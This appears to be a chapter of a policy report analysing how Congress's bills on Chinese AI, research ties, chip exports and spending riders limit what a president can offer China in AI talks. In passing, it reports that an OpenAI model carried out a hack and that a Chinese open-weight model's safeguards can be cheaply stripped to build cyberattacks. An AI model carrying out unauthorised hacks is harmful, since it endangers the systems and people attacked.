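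Part of the idea still became law in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek, or by the related firm High Flyer, from its systems, and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the defence secretary can waive the ban for research or testing, and only has to "consider" guidance against other Chinese AI. The statute is therefore narrower than the ban on all AI from China described in WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A separate section, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, bars DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

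Members of Congress kept proposing more bills. A September 2026 bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In the week of Xi's visit to Washington, Republicans John Cornyn and David McCormick and Democrats John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego introduced a Senate bill to keep Chinese technology out of AI data centres that run critical government systems, according to a summary of a Reuters story by Куницына (2026), in *В США представили законопроект, запрещающий технологии КНР в госсистемах с ИИ*. These bills would not stop a president from talking to Xi about AI. Two Democrats sponsored the Senate bill while Xi was in the country, so they evidently either didn't think it would harm the talks or didn't mind if it did.

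Moolenaar's committee and the Homeland Security Committee issued the November report after a seven-month investigation of companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The report recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen compared Chinese AI to Huawei telecoms equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove. They expect AI to be harder to trace, because anyone can copy a model, adapt it and build it into other products under a new name.

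Some of their evidence is also a reason to negotiate. They cite a finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A ban on American companies using the model doesn't protect them from criminals who use it. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing such models, and Washington might want to ask for this, perhaps in return for similar limits on American releases.

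### Research partnerships

Moolenaar has also led the effort to stop federal research money from supporting work with China. His SAFE Research Act of 2025 would deny federal science grants to university researchers who have ties to a "hostile foreign entity" or whose collaborators do. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), the ban would cover ties from the previous five years, though researchers could avoid it by ending those ties within 90 days of the law taking effect. Co-authors and former doctoral students could count as collaborators.

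Hostile entities would include Chinese organisations on any of a dozen government lists, and any organisation under Beijing's jurisdiction or influence that supports certain activities, including military modernisation and developing technology with both civilian and military uses. A Chinese university with a good AI department could easily meet the second description.

If an American professor with a federal grant wanted to build a safety test with such a university, the agency could waive the ban on national security grounds. It would have to notify Congress and justify the waiver within 30 days of making the award. Shared safety work would therefore still be possible, but Moolenaar and other hawks would soon learn about the work and could hold hearings. The act wouldn't apply to a company's own laboratory or to talks between officials.

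The House included the act in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. University associations called its definitions "enormously broad" and complained that no committee had properly debated them (Zhang 2025, *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties*). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the act contradicted exemptions in an earlier law. The Senate's version of the NDAA did not contain the act, and negotiators left it out of the final law, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). The final law does include a smaller restriction, which limits Pentagon funding for researchers who receive support from institutions on a Pentagon list (AAU, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*).

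In May 2026 Moolenaar and Banks, both Republicans, tried again with a simpler bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) would forbid using federal research awards for work with listed entities, including joint papers, shared data and joint laboratories. It has no five-year review of a researcher's past. An agency could waive the ban for a clear scientific or security purpose that "cannot reasonably be achieved" without the collaboration, which would leave room for some joint work. A safety test that both governments are supposed to trust fits that description well, since the United States can't build one alone. The House sent the bill to the Science Committee.

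Moolenaar said the bill would turn the Trump administration's actions into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). Two months later the National Science Foundation announced a similar policy without waiting for Congress, and the committee welcomed it. A future president could order the foundation to drop that policy, but would need a waiver or a new law if Congress had passed the bill.

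That May, two more bills targeted universities directly. Republicans Rick Scott and Elise Stefanik and Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed ending federal funding for universities that take research money from China or have a branch campus there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan group introduces bill axing grants to US universities* (2026). Under such a law, an American university would be reluctant to host a safety laboratory that Beijing helped pay for, even if the White House wanted one.

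### Bills that could help an agreement

The members of Congress who asked for talks with China in September 2026 did so in letters, which have no legal force. A statute could fund a team of technical negotiators, or require the State Department to draft a plan for an agreement and report on progress. It probably could not make a president negotiate, because presidents of both parties have insisted that the Constitution leaves that decision to them.

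Bills that regulate AI at home may matter more for mutual limits than bills that cut ties with China. After an OpenAI model carried out a hack, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, July 2026). That power would help a president keep a promise to Xi to limit American AI.

### What an unpassed bill is evidence of

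Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by August 2026, and that one dealt with intimate images rather than China. Because so few AI bills become law, the failure of S. 321 doesn't prove that the Senate opposed it. The bill's text is still good evidence of what Hawley wanted in January 2025.

The lack of cosponsors is more informative. Senators can easily cosponsor a colleague's bill, yet none cosponsored S. 321 in almost two years. Perhaps Hawley never asked. But other China hawks in the Senate were interested in the subject. Banks sponsored a bill on research ties, with provisions for waivers, and Scott sponsored bills on both universities and government use of Chinese AI. They may have thought S. 321 went too far.

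The SAFE Research Act is better evidence of resistance, because the House had already accepted it and the negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. The House voted on the whole defence bill, so that vote is much weaker evidence of support for the Act.

Failed bills can also come back. In 2024 members proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies, and a year later similar language went into the NDAA, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). An American company invited to join a long research project with China would have to consider that a bill now stuck in committee could become law during the project. All unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next one.

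## Chip control bills and the 2027 defence authorization act

Three bills on AI chips are much closer to becoming law than Hawley's bill to end AI research with China ever was. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would make exporters track where their chips end up, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, signalled for the first time that he supported adding chip bills to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

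The three bills are the best evidence so far of what Congress will vote for on AI and China. They would also restrict a president's use of chips as a bargaining tool.

### Why Congress is stricter than Trump

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The next month the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. It capped shipments of each chip at half that chip's American sales. Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that China could still buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

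David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because a ban would send customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Treasury would also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. Supporters of the bills think a shortage of computing power is China's main constraint. The hawkish advocacy group FDD Action, in its endorsement *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), cites an estimate by the former official Chris McGuire that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

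Roll Call reported that actual sales have been tiny, but Congress and the White House also disagree about what export controls are for. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, writes that the United States had long treated export controls as a non-negotiable security matter, while Trump used them as part of trade policy. A president bargaining with Xi has a reason to keep chips available as a concession. Members of Congress have no part in the bargaining, so they give up little by ruling out a concession.

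### A ban on the best chips

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. House Republicans wanted oversight like that which Congress has over arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would require the Commerce Department to send two committees each proposed licence for an advanced chip at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution in that time, but the text had no permanent ban.

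To block a sale, Congress would have to pass a resolution and override any veto within the 30 days. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the law that Mast copied, none of which stopped a sale. Mast's bill would still let supporters of a resolution use a faster procedure in the Senate, so the administration would probably have to defend an unpopular sale in public.

By the time Mast's committee voted in January 2026, the bill also required the Commerce Department to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip, and the president could not waive the rule in an emergency.

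Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sets the main threshold for the ban at 21,000 in "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H200 falls below that threshold, and its best Blackwell chips, a generation newer, are above it. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the threshold drops to 4,800. Nvidia had earlier designed a chip, the H20, to fall just under the limits then in force, and the lower threshold would stop it from doing that again.

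Under the Senate text, Congress would get 30 days' notice of a licence for a lesser chip such as the H200, but would have no joint resolution or other special procedure for blocking it. Before approving a sale, officials would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the Chinese military or intelligence services, and that the sale will not harm America's lead over China in installed computing power. Taken literally, the second condition would make it hard to approve any large order, since every chip that goes to China narrows the lead a little.

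The version that went into the Senate's NDAA in July seems milder. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks reposted, reported that senators had cut this from two years. For less advanced chips, officials would certify that a sale would not undermine American supply, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or let unauthorised people use the chips remotely. Commerce would also have to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The April version would have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until shortly after Congress received that strategy. Banks does not list either measure among the July version's main provisions.

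Banks presents the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law, which is accurate for the top chips, since Trump already refuses to sell them. The ban would constrain him only if he changed his mind, as he did with the H20, which he banned in April 2025 and allowed again a few months later. If Trump signs the NDAA in December 2026 and the 18 months start then, the ban will end in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office. It would bind that president only if Congress renewed it.

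Trump would have a hard time arguing that Congress has no right to do this, because the Constitution gives it the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has also used an NDAA this way before. Khawam cites the fiscal 1999 act, in which Congress, worried about technology reaching China, reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

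### Tracking chips after the sale

Smugglers have brought advanced American chips to China through other countries, and the Chip Security Act is meant to catch them. In June 2026 its House sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the House's NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

Under that text, the Commerce Department would first study which methods work and report to Congress within 210 days. Within a year it would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be as simple as an inspector counting the chips in a data centre, or a regular statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. It could also be a "ping" test, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because signals take time to travel,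 a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a chip meant for Malaysia were in Shenzhen, its reply to a server in Malaysia would take too long.

Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. The text does not require a kill switch, or a location check that would mean changing the hardware. Officials could waive the rules if tracking overburdened American companies and foreign competitors were selling enough untracked chips, but they would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and show their figures.

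Tom Cotton's Senate version would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress.

### Pressing allies over chipmaking machines

China could get around a chip ban by making better chips itself, but it needs foreign machines to do that. The most important come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. American companies complain that when Washington restricts only them, foreign competitors get the orders.

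The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give officials 150 days to persuade the allies to adopt matching controls. Officials would then have to certify to Congress that the allies had done so, or take action. If the allies refused, Washington would use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company such as ASML that kept servicing machines in China could be fined or cut off from American technology. In the past, the United States adopted stricter rules first and gave the Dutch and Japanese time to follow.

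The bill would control exports of some machines to any customer in China, including the deep ultraviolet immersion machines that ASML makes. It would also name five Chinese chip companies in the statute, so officials could not quietly remove one. The sponsors have dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

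The Dutch government has objected to the bill. Senator Andy Kim, one of its sponsors, said it "reinforces using diplomacy" to build a common approach with allies, Manufacturing Dive reported, though the bill backs that diplomacy with a threat if allies don't comply within the 150 days. If they do comply, an American president will find it harder to offer China the machines later, because the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to change their rules too.

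### What Congress has voted for

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved versions of all three bills. It passed AI Overwatch 42-2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. The Chip Security Act passed 42-0 on 26 March, according to the *Chip Security Act* page of the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The MATCH Act vote was reportedly 36-8.

Most Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee went against Sacks, a White House official, on the AI Overwatch bill. He had shared a social media post that described the bill as an assault on presidential authority, adding the comment "Correct". But 42 members are less than a tenth of the House, and people who join the committee may care more about China than their colleagues do.

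Votes by a whole chamber are harder to interpret. The House passed its 2027 NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, mostly along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The bill included the SAVE America Act, a disputed Republican measure on voter eligibility (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). A Democrat who wanted every possible chip control could easily have voted no. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the NDAA because of its cost and the war with Iran, just as the chip bills were being added to it.

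The Senate came closest to a vote on chips in October 2025, when it passed the previous year's NDAA 77-20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The bill included Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to China. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the act was part of a package of noncontroversial amendments. The 77 senators were therefore voting for the whole bill rather than for chip restrictions in particular, though evidently none of them objected to the restrictions strongly enough to vote against it.

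Even with these weaknesses, the chip control bills have a far stronger record than the bills on research ties. Hawley's bill, S. 321, never got a cosponsor or a committee vote. The Senate's AI Overwatch Act started with six sponsors, three from each party. One likely reason is that chip controls put most of their costs on a few large companies, while S. 321 would have burdened universities and almost everyone who writes software. An advanced chip is also much easier to define than AI research.

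Warren, who leads AI Overwatch with Banks, also signed the September letter asking Trump for an agreement on AI. If the administration read the committee votes as hostility to any deal, it would misjudge some of the lawmakers whose support it needs.

### Where the bills stand

In mid-July, Senate leaders put the three bills into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill agree on before the floor debate. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's chip-tracking bill. But the debate did not start, and the NDAA was delayed until after the November elections. So *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compared the two chambers' bills in October, had to use the Armed Services Committee's version for the Senate.

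Tim Scott's approval mattered because his committee is responsible for export controls in the Senate. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Faisal cited a Bloomberg report that the final text could come out within days. As of 5 December, there were no reports that Congress had released the text, voted on it or sent it to Trump.

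It is also unclear what Trump will do. The administration had taken no public position on the bills by mid-July. When Democrats attacked Trump's record in September, the White House spokesman defended Trump's export controls without endorsing or opposing the bills. Sacks's "Correct" is the clearest sign of disapproval, but it was about the House version in January, and the later version is closer to Trump's policy.

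Negotiators could still drop the chip control bills from the final NDAA. The GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate as part of an NDAA, but negotiators removed it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. This time, more of the people who could remove the bills have agreed to them. If the bills stay in, Trump could stop them only by vetoing the whole NDAA.

The NDAA's other China provisions would do less to limit what a president can offer Beijing. The main subjects were Taiwan, AI and supply chains, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). The House version would bar the Pentagon from buying certain chips made in China from silicon carbide, a material used in power electronics. According to the research group LawAI, the drafts also cover autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's AI purchases and adversaries' AI abilities.

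### What a president could still offer

Officials could keep holding talks and exchanging safety tests if the bills became law, because the bills regulate chips and chipmaking machines. The AI Overwatch text would not stop an American scientist from sending a Chinese colleague a method for checking whether a model can design a virus. The bills would restrict joint work only if it needed hardware. If a Chinese institute wanted Blackwell chips for a joint test, the Commerce Department would have to refuse. The institute could instead use Chinese chips, or H200s if it got a licence, or the Americans could run the test at home and share the results.

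Offers to share technology would be the most restricted. For 18 months a president could not promise Xi the best American chips without going back to Congress, even in return for an excellent agreement. The president could still offer the H200 as a smaller concession, but each licence would require certifications that critics in Congress could challenge. None of the three bills would stop a president from offering China a copy of an AI model, which is odd if the aim is to protect America's lead in AI.

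A president could still propose mutual limits, with Washington restricting American companies if Beijing restricted Chinese ones. But the president could not also offer Blackwell chips, which Beijing might want more than American self-restraint.

A joint laboratory's access to the banned chips would depend on where the two governments put it. The Senate's April text covers any organisation located in China, so a laboratory in Shanghai could not import the chips even if an American company ran it. A laboratory in Switzerland might be able to, provided it had no Chinese parent company. A laboratory in the United States would not need to import them.

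### Does an embargo make Beijing negotiate?

Supporters of the bills could reply that China will negotiate seriously only if it cannot get the chips any other way. Some evidence supports this. While the Biden administration kept its controls tight, Chinese officials lobbied hard for more powerful chips. After Trump banned the H20 and then allowed it again, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. It cited security, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and hold out for better chips. A few months later Trump offered the much better H200. Beijing hesitated over that too, which McGuire called "almost certainly a negotiating tactic".

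If this account is right, Beijing learned that it gains by waiting, and a ban that Trump cannot lift alone would give Beijing less reason to wait. This is the best argument for putting the ban in a statute. It also fits Salib's argument about threatening trade.

But the threat of an embargo only works if Beijing believes that concessions will end it. Under the AI Overwatch Act, a president could not promise that. Xi could agree to inspections of Chinese data centres and then see Congress renew the ban. The ban's 18-month limit eases this problem somewhat, because an American negotiator could tell Beijing that the administration would oppose a renewal. But that would not reassure Beijing much when so many members of both parties support the ban. Khawam argues that Congress would do better to review sales of the top chips than to ban them, partly because a president could then propose a sale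 and quietly withdraw it if Congress objected.

The ban's value as leverage depends on how badly China needs the chips. McGuire estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Lin Junyang, who led AI work at Alibaba, said that American computing power might be ten to a hundred times China's. But Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told Chinese state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If China intends to replace American chips whatever happens, the ban will lose its value as leverage once Chinese chips are good enough. Sacks argues that an embargo makes that happen sooner.

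Even a Chinese government desperate for chips might prefer to offer trade concessions unrelated to AI in exchange for them. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported Beijing's complaints about the three bills, but those complaints do not show that it would accept limits on Chinese AI to get rid of the bills. Xi agreed to the SI Dialogue while H200s were on sale and the bills were pending, so his agreement does not show whether the threat of tighter controls makes Beijing more willing to cooperate. A firm embargo probably makes Beijing more willing to talk about chips, but a statutory ban makes it harder for a president to close a deal.

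### Using chip tracking to check an agreement

The Chip Security Act could help with mutual limits, although its sponsors wrote it to stop smuggling. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues depends on governments knowing where AI chips are, and Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department record the locations of American chips abroad. The bill would also help diplomacy if several years of tracking showed which methods are hard to cheat.

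The record would have large gaps, however, because it would leave out Huawei's chips and any others that China makes for itself. A ping can show where a chip is but not whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Beijing has already cited security worries as a reason to avoid American chips, so it would be unlikely to trust a tracking system that only Washington could read. Beijing would also want to see where American companies keep their chips, but Huizenga's text does not apply to chips inside the United States.

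## What a president can offer without a vote in Congress

If the chip bills pass, a president will temporarily lose the power to offer China the best American chips. Much of what else a president might offer needs no vote in Congress. On 11 November 2026, Scott Bessent announced that the two countries had launched their dialogue on AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Congress had not voted on the dialogue and did not have to. How much further a president could go alone depends on the legal form of the deal and on what officials would have to do to carry it out.

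### Four forms a deal can take

The easiest form of agreement is a political understanding, in which two leaders state what their countries intend to do. It isn't legally binding, so Congress has no vote and neither country breaks international law by dropping it. The SI Dialogue fits this description, as does the Shenzhen understanding about humans in military decisions, at least by Bessent's account. A political understanding can still be long and demanding. The Obama administration treated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as one, and it ran to more than 100 pages and let inspectors into Iranian nuclear sites.

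An executive agreement binds the country under international law. The president needs a legal basis to conclude one, which can be a constitutional power or an existing statute. Administrations have sometimes relied on statutes that did not explicitly authorise new agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*. A president could argue, for instance, that the Commerce Department's power to license chip exports includes the power to promise Beijing licences.

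When existing law isn't enough, Congress can approve an agreement by passing a new law. If every member votes, that takes 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, where 60 votes are usually needed to end debate first. Congress has approved most big trade agreements this way. Legal scholars still disagree about whether an ordinary law can always replace a treaty. The courts haven't settled the matter, partly because they have dismissed challenges as political questions or for lack of standing.

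A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The House does not vote on the treaty itself, only on any money or domestic law it requires.

A deal that gets more votes should be harder for the next president to drop, but even overwhelming Senate support doesn't guarantee that it will last. In March 2015 Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen", and Donald Trump left the Iran deal in 2018. A year later, without asking the Senate, he also withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it had approved by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. Chinese negotiators would therefore have some reason to doubt any American promise, and a treaty would reassure them less than one might expect given how hard it is to get one through the Senate.

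### The duty to tell Congress

A president who acts alone still has to report most agreements to Congress. Congress imposed this requirement in the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 because it feared that presidents were using executive agreements to avoid the Senate, sometimes without Congress knowing. A 2022 amendment extended the act to some non-binding deals, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains.

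Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of state must send Congress a monthly list of the previous month's agreements, with their texts and a detailed description of the legal authority for each. Officials must also report a non-binding deal if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy. The chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee can also require a report on such a deal by asking in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. The State Department then has 120 days to publish most of the texts.

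An AI incident channel between the two largest AI powers would almost certainly be significant enough to require reporting. It is less clear whether the Shenzhen understanding must be reported, because the law exempts non-binding deals that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority, as *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* describes. If Trump made that promise as president, his officials should report it, but they might not have to report detailed rules that the Pentagon later based on it and agreed with the Chinese military.

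Members of Congress can hold hearings on agreements reported to them, but the reports come after the deals are made and don't give Congress the power to stop them. Before the 2022 change, researchers who sued for records found many agreements that officials had reported late or never published. Under the State Department's rules in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an agreement stays valid even if officials don't follow the reporting procedures.

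### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has tried before to stop part of the executive branch from dealing with China. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the government's science agencies, added a rider to a spending law. It barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically allowed it. The rider also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors.

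Three weeks later the science office broke the ban. Its director, John Holdren, led a meeting on innovation policy with China's science minister on 6 May, hosted a dinner for Chinese officials two days later, and then spoke at a larger dialogue run by the Treasury and the State Department. Nine staff members helped, and the events cost the office about $3,500. One aim of the innovation meeting, which Wolf presumably shared, was to persuade China to drop procurement and patent policies that hurt American companies.

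The day after the talks ended, Wolf asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Holdren's office had broken the law. Holdren's office didn't deny doing what the rider prohibited, but argued that the rider was unconstitutional because the president alone decides who speaks to foreign governments and what they talk about.

The Justice Department agreed with the office. Its *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (September 2011) concluded that Congress may not use its control of money to take over a power that it could not control directly. The department considered Holdren's policy discussions with Chinese officials to be diplomacy, which Congress could not bar. Congress also could not bar the work that made the discussions possible, including staff preparation, travel, translation and meals. Even "small gifts"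 for Chinese delegations were protected, provided that Congress had given the office money for gifts in general.

GAO reached the opposite conclusion three weeks later. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told a House hearing that the rider's wording was clear and that Holdren's office had violated it. The office had therefore also violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't provided. GAO refused to consider whether the rider was constitutional, saying that was a question for the courts and that it would apply the law as written until a court ruled otherwise.

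So the Justice Department and GAO were not really answering the same question, and no court has settled the matter. Each also had an interest in its answer, since the Justice Department belongs to the executive branch and GAO works for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)*, the Supreme Court has said that the president has exclusive power to negotiate with foreign countries, but only in remarks that did not decide a case. A president can reasonably expect to win this argument but cannot be certain of it.

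In practice Holdren won the legal fight easily, because the Justice Department would have had to bring any prosecution and had already advised that his talks were lawful. Wolf asked the department to hold Holdren "to full account" anyway, SpaceNews reported. But the meetings, which had cost $3,500, put his office's budget at risk. In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut it from $6.6 million to $3 million, and Wolf's subcommittee complained of "a lack of respect" for Congress, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*.

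Congress has kept renewing the rider, and the version in the fiscal 2026 spending bill still names both NASA and the science office (Congressional Record, 2026). Unlike the 2011 text, it exempts an activity if the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies that the activity carries no risk of giving China information with national or economic security implications and won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found directly responsible for human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to the appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda and the names of the main participants. NASA has still managed a few narrow exchanges, such as sharing orbital data in 2021 so that American and Chinese spacecraft would not collide at Mars.

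### What a similar rider on AI would stop

The current rider doesn't restrict the SI Dialogue as long as Bessent's Treasury runs it, because the rider names neither the Treasury nor the State Department. If the White House science office joined the talks, the office would have to certify each meeting a month ahead or rely on the Justice Department's opinion.

If Congress wanted to end the talks with a new rider on AI, the wording would determine which departments it bound. The Wolf Amendment covers only money from the act it appears in, so a rider worded the same way would miss the Treasury, which gets its money elsewhere. But a clause on Guantanamo prisoners in the same 2026 bill covers money from "this or any other Act", and an AI rider with that wording could bind every department.

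Even then, on the Justice Department's view, Bessent could go on meeting Chinese officials, with a full staff and a government plane. The incident channel would probably survive too, since a warning from one government to another is diplomacy. The protection also covers some technical work. In 2011 the department's lawyers said the science office could support a group of outside experts who checked whether China was keeping its commitments, because negotiators needed that information. American AI experts who advised Bessent on whether China was honouring a deal could make the same argument.

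A rider would be much more effective against the work that follows a deal, because a president could agree with Xi to do something and then have no money to do it. The Justice Department accepted that Congress may restrict how agencies carry out an agreement, as long as the restriction doesn't interfere with diplomacy itself. Its example was a conference to help American businesses meet energy targets that the science office had negotiated with China. Congress could refuse to pay for that, for government scientists to test models with a Chinese laboratory, or for officials to escort Chinese inspectors around an American data centre.

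If the rider copied the Wolf exemption, the exemption would help very little. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains information about biological weapons, so nobody could honestly certify, as the exemption requires, that sharing it carries no risk for national security. The exemption would only work for sharing fairly harmless material, such as published standards or the format of an incident report.

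Congress could write a more precise restriction. The 2026 bill also forbids agencies to spend its money on implementing the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States signed in 2013, until the Senate approves it. A similar clause for an AI treaty would let a president discuss the treaty but stop agencies from spending the bill's money to implement it before the Senate approved it. Members can also monitor contacts with China. The bill requires the Commerce Department, whose staff test AI models, to report every quarter on official travel to China, so Congress would soon learn of a series of visits to Chinese laboratories.

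None of these riders would bind a company that spent its own money. For that, Congress would need a law like Hawley's.

### The science agreement that Biden renewed

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in January 1979. It is an executive agreement, so the Senate never voted on it. Government agencies have used it as the framework for about 70 smaller deals, on subjects from crops to nuclear safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). It lapsed in August 2024 while the two governments were negotiating new terms, and they extended it for five years on 13 December, five weeks before Joe Biden left office.

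The new version of the US-China science and technology agreement is much narrower. It covers only work between the two governments, and only in the hard sciences, whereas the old text also encouraged cooperation between universities and other non-government bodies. The US also obtained an annex on data exchange and promises about the safety of visiting researchers. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy describe these changes in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*. Agencies must now also clear technical projects within the US government first, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), which calls the result "a narrow and weak bridge".

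Whether the agreement excludes AI depends on how literally one reads the State Department's statement that it "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* explained that these technologies include AI, and *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) took the statement to mean that the agreement explicitly excludes them. But CSIS and China IPR both discuss the published text, and neither mentions a clause that names AI. An official who wanted to test a model's safety with Chinese scientists might argue that testing isn't development. It would be safer to sign a separate agreement on AI, which the science agreement doesn't prevent.

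Members of Congress had asked for more than a narrower agreement. In September 2024 the House passed a bill by Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, that would have required 15 days' notice of any renewal, protections for human rights and restrictions on research with military uses, but it never became law. On 12 December, after hearing that the renewal was coming, fourteen House members asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to wait until Trump took office. Moolenaar, Barr and colleagues (2024) wrote that a last-minute renewal would "tie the hands" of the next administration. The State Department signed the renewal the next day. Five Republican senators, led by Jim Risch of Idaho, then asked the administration to reverse the decision. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reproduces their letter in *Risch, Colleagues Demand U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Be Revoked*.

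The complaint about tied hands was weak, because a president can leave an executive agreement without a vote. Rather than withdraw, Trump's State Department published the text in April 2025. The senators' better argument was that the agreement gives universities and companies "top cover" to keep working with China. Congress may still have influenced the terms. Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that the administration that negotiated the agreement narrowed its scope partly to reduce opposition at home, although it may simply have wanted to limit its promises to things the governments control. If they are right about the opposition, AI was one of the things the administration gave up to keep the rest.

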